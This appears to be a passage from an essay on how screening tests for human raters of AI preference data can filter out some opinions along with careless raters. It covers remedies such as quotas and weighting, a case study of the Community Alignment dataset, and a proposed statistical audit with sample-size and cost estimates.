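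A second reason to screen raters is to keep harmful views out of the data. Díaz and colleagues published a set of questions for people who build datasets, including "Are there certain perspectives that would be harmful to include?" They illustrate this question with an imaginary project to label 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The team doesn't want raters who take part in hateful online communities, so it picks several tweets it considers unambiguously toxic and rejects anyone who doesn't label them toxic.

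If one of those tweets threatened to burn down a mosque, I think the rule would be reasonable for a content-moderation dataset. But everyone on a team can agree that an item has one clear answer and still be wrong. If a team like Goyal and colleagues' control pool had used the sarcastic comment about a white gunman as a screening question, it would have rejected every African American rater who judged that comment. The screen would also admit people with hateful views who know which answer the team expects.

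Díaz and colleagues also ask which perspectives a project should favor, and whether the pool includes people from the communities the model will affect. Written answers to these questions let outsiders see that the developer excluded some opinions on purpose, though they don't make the screen fair.

Weak comprehension is the third reason. Suppose a test quotes a dinner guest who says "I wouldn't say no to another slice" and asks whether the guest wants more cake. Someone who answers "no" has misread a common idiom and may misjudge English replies in the same way. The question is fair for people who will rate conversational English but a poor one for people who will rate Hindi or check arithmetic.

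### Changing the test

The simplest remedy is to score only the factual questions. On the earlier test with four factual questions and six questions of taste, a pass mark of nine out of ten would admit 74% of the reference group and 17% of the focal group. Both groups answer the factual questions equally well, so a pass mark of three out of those four would admit 95% of each group.

Four questions are too few, however, because someone who tosses a coin on yes-or-no questions would pass 31% of the time. With ten factual questions and a pass mark of eight, 93% of careful people pass and only 5% of coin-tossers do, though the developer has to write and check more questions. The developer can still ask the questions of taste to learn what applicants think, as long as nobody fails because of them. The test won't catch people who concentrate during it and click at random afterwards, so the developer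 should keep asking some factual questions during the work.

The developer can also train people who fail. Sackett and colleagues note that tests of job knowledge suit experienced applicants, but are less suitable for entry-level jobs where people learn the skills after hiring. Most raters learn the guidelines on the job, so it makes little sense to reject applicants who don't know them yet. If 15% of group A and 30% of group B fail, and training helps half of those who failed in each group to pass, the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.82 to 0.92. The developer has to pay for the extra hours. A bigger risk is teaching raters the researchers' opinions, so the training should cover the software, the instructions and factual mistakes, but not which jokes are funny.

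A third option is to remove fewer people. Agreement filters start to distort ratings once they remove more than about 5% of raters, and attention checks can also be more lenient. Suppose everyone takes three attention checks, each with four options. Careful people in group A fail 10% of the checks, careful people in group B fail 15%, and people clicking at random fail 75%.

| Rule | Careful people in A removed | Careful people in B removed | Random clickers removed | Ratio for careful people |
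|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove after one failure | 27% | 39% | 98% | 0.84 |
| Remove after two failures | 3% | 6% | 84% | 0.97 |

The second rule lets in 16% of the people who click at random, instead of 2%. I think that's usually a good trade, since random clicks do limited harm and the developer can add more checks later.

### Changing the pool

Recruiting by quota keeps the same test but changes how many people from each group take it. In the running example, 120 of 200 applicants from A and 40 of 100 from B pass. To fill a pool of 160 in which B keeps its original one-third share of the applicants, the developer would need about 133 applicants from B and 178 from A.

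This restores the number of raters from B, but not any opinions that the test filters out within B. Quotas also work only for traits that the developer can ask about and legally use in hiring. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 30 dataset builders. Some said that vendors wouldn't reveal who their raters were, and one said that some personal questions may be illegal in certain countries.

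Weighting has the same limit. It is cheaper because it needs no extra raters, but it makes the results less precise. A common measure of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each rater's weight. When 40 of 160 raters come from B, restoring B's share lowers the effective sample size only slightly, to about 154. If only ten of the 160 came from B, each would have to count as more than five people, and the effective sample size would fall to about 71. One eccentric rater could then noticeably change what the model learns about group B.

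A more direct remedy would be to adjust the test scores. In the 1980s the US Employment Service did this with an aptitude test, reporting each person's rank within their own racial or ethnic group. If group B's average is half a standard deviation below group A's, someone who scores at A's average would be at the 50th percentile in A and the 69th in B. Supporters saw this as a way to use an imperfect test without excluding so many minority applicants. Critics objected that two people with identical answers received different scores because of their race.

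Congress sided with the critics in 1991 and barred employers from adjusting test scores or setting separate cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Weighting ratings after hiring is probably different, because it changes how much a rater's opinion counts in training, not who gets the job.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Community Alignment shows how hard these remedies are to put into practice. Its creators wanted raters who resembled the users of generative AI in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They gave a vendor targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education, and the vendor paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. The instructions told raters to rely only on their own opinions and not to consider what the company might value.

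Everyone first completed ten training tasks. About 9% of these were attention tests like the one about the science essay, and the researchers removed anyone who failed two or more. At that rate, each person saw about one test on average, so most people could hardly have failed twice during training unless the tests were unevenly distributed. The vendor organised raters into groups of 500, each from one country and language, and a group could start the main work only after it had passed at least 85% of its attention tests.

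Raters also had to explain their choices in writing. Auditors graded a sample of explanations from more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality, and at least 85% of a group's explanations had to be medium or better. During the main work, raters explained 28% of their choices. The researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI to write them.

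Asking raters for reasons is a good way to check their effort without checking their opinions. An auditor can accept "I preferred D because it mentions prayer" without wanting a reply that mentions prayer. But everyone had to write in English so that the vendor's managers could read the explanations, and clumsy English could look like carelessness. The vendor also required some English at the start, and the researchers acknowledge that the data may not represent places where people don't speak it. Letting people write in their own language and translating the explanations would probably be a better check.

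The quotas only partly worked. The people invited matched the targets better than those who did the work, and men made up 69% of the Indian raters. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment for underrepresented groups. They then selected a subset of 2,215 people from the full 3,603 that was roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, which left out 39% of the raters. They couldn't balance education, and about three quarters of the Indians in the subset had completed at least post-secondary education.

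The researchers removed more than 350 people in all, but they don't report removals by country, age, gender, ethnicity or education. The published tables describe only the people in the dataset, so pass rates could have differed greatly between groups or not at all. For example, about 270 of the 3,603 people in the dataset were 55 or older. If none of the 350 removed people are in the dataset and 27 of them were 55 or older, older people passed about as often as younger people. If 100 of them were, 73% of older people passed, compared with 93% of younger people, a ratio of 0.79.

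Removals by age group are worth checking because people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that many needed help by video call. Offering that help was a good decision and probably kept some capable people in the pool. The researchers presumably still have the figures and could publish them with very little work.

### An audit that would settle the question

Community Alignment's creators could report who failed, but not whether the people they removed would have changed the model. To find that out, a developer must keep failed applicants' answers and let some of those applicants do the job. An audit of one screen could work like this:

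1. Give everyone the screen, and record their answers and demographic details separately from the hiring decision.
2. Admit people who pass, plus a random sample of those who fail, at the same pay. Tell applicants in advance that the sample exists, but don't tell anyone during the trial who failed.
3. Have both groups rate the same material, including ordinary pairs of answers, factual questions and repeated pairs.
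4. Compare the two groups' accuracy, consistency and preferences.
5. Train reward models with and without the ratings from people who failed, and test both on the choices of other applicants.

The running example gives an idea of the numbers needed. The screen lowered support for X by 2.9 points because 48.75% of the people who passed preferred X, compared with 55% of those who failed.

The audit must therefore be able to detect a difference of 6.25 points. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

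n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

where δ is the difference and σ is the standard deviation between raters. Suppose X and Y are gentle and blunt styles, each person judges 150 pairs that contrast them, and people's underlying preferences have a standard deviation of 20 points. Random variation in their choices raises σ to about 20.4 points, so the audit needs about 170 people who passed and 170 who failed. If each person judged only one pair, it would need about 1,000 per group.

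With 20 factual questions and 20 repeated pairs added, the 340 people would make 64,600 judgments. At two minutes per judgment and $20 an hour, this would cost about $43,000, plus fees. With the factual questions, the developer could detect a gap in accuracy of roughly 3.5 points. The developer would need about four times as many people to detect an equally large difference between the opinions the screen removes from A and those it removes from B.

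To compare the reward models fairly, the developer should train one to represent all applicants and the other only on ratings from those who passed. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 pass, and the developer samples 170 from each group. Each sampled person who failed then represents 4.7 applicants and each who passed represents 1.2, so their ratings should be weighted accordingly when training the first model. Both models should get the same number of ratings, because a model trained on more data may improve for that reason alone. A third model, trained on a random selection of applicants, would show how much change to expect from removing people at random. The developer should repeat the comparison with different samples of people.

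To test the models, the developer would need choices from applicants whose ratings weren't used to train either model. If the two models disagree on 10% of pairs and one matches these choices two percentage points more often overall, about 2,000 test pairs would be enough to detect the difference. More would be better because choices by the same person aren't independent. The test should include plenty of questions about tone, offensiveness and politics, because an average dominated by arithmetic questions could hide the effect.

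A screen as strict as Meta's ten-question test would be harder to audit. Only 29 people passed, so the developer would have to combine about six rounds of hiring to get 170 people who passed. Vendors may also refuse to share demographic details, but they could give the developer coded group labels without names.

If the people who failed make more factual mistakes and often contradict themselves, the screen is mostly removing careless raters. If they are just as accurate and consistent but prefer different answers, it is filtering opinions. Many screens probably do both. In that case, the developer should test whether adding ratings from only the accurate, consistent people who failed changes the reward model. If it does, the developer can admit them and keep the rest of the screen.
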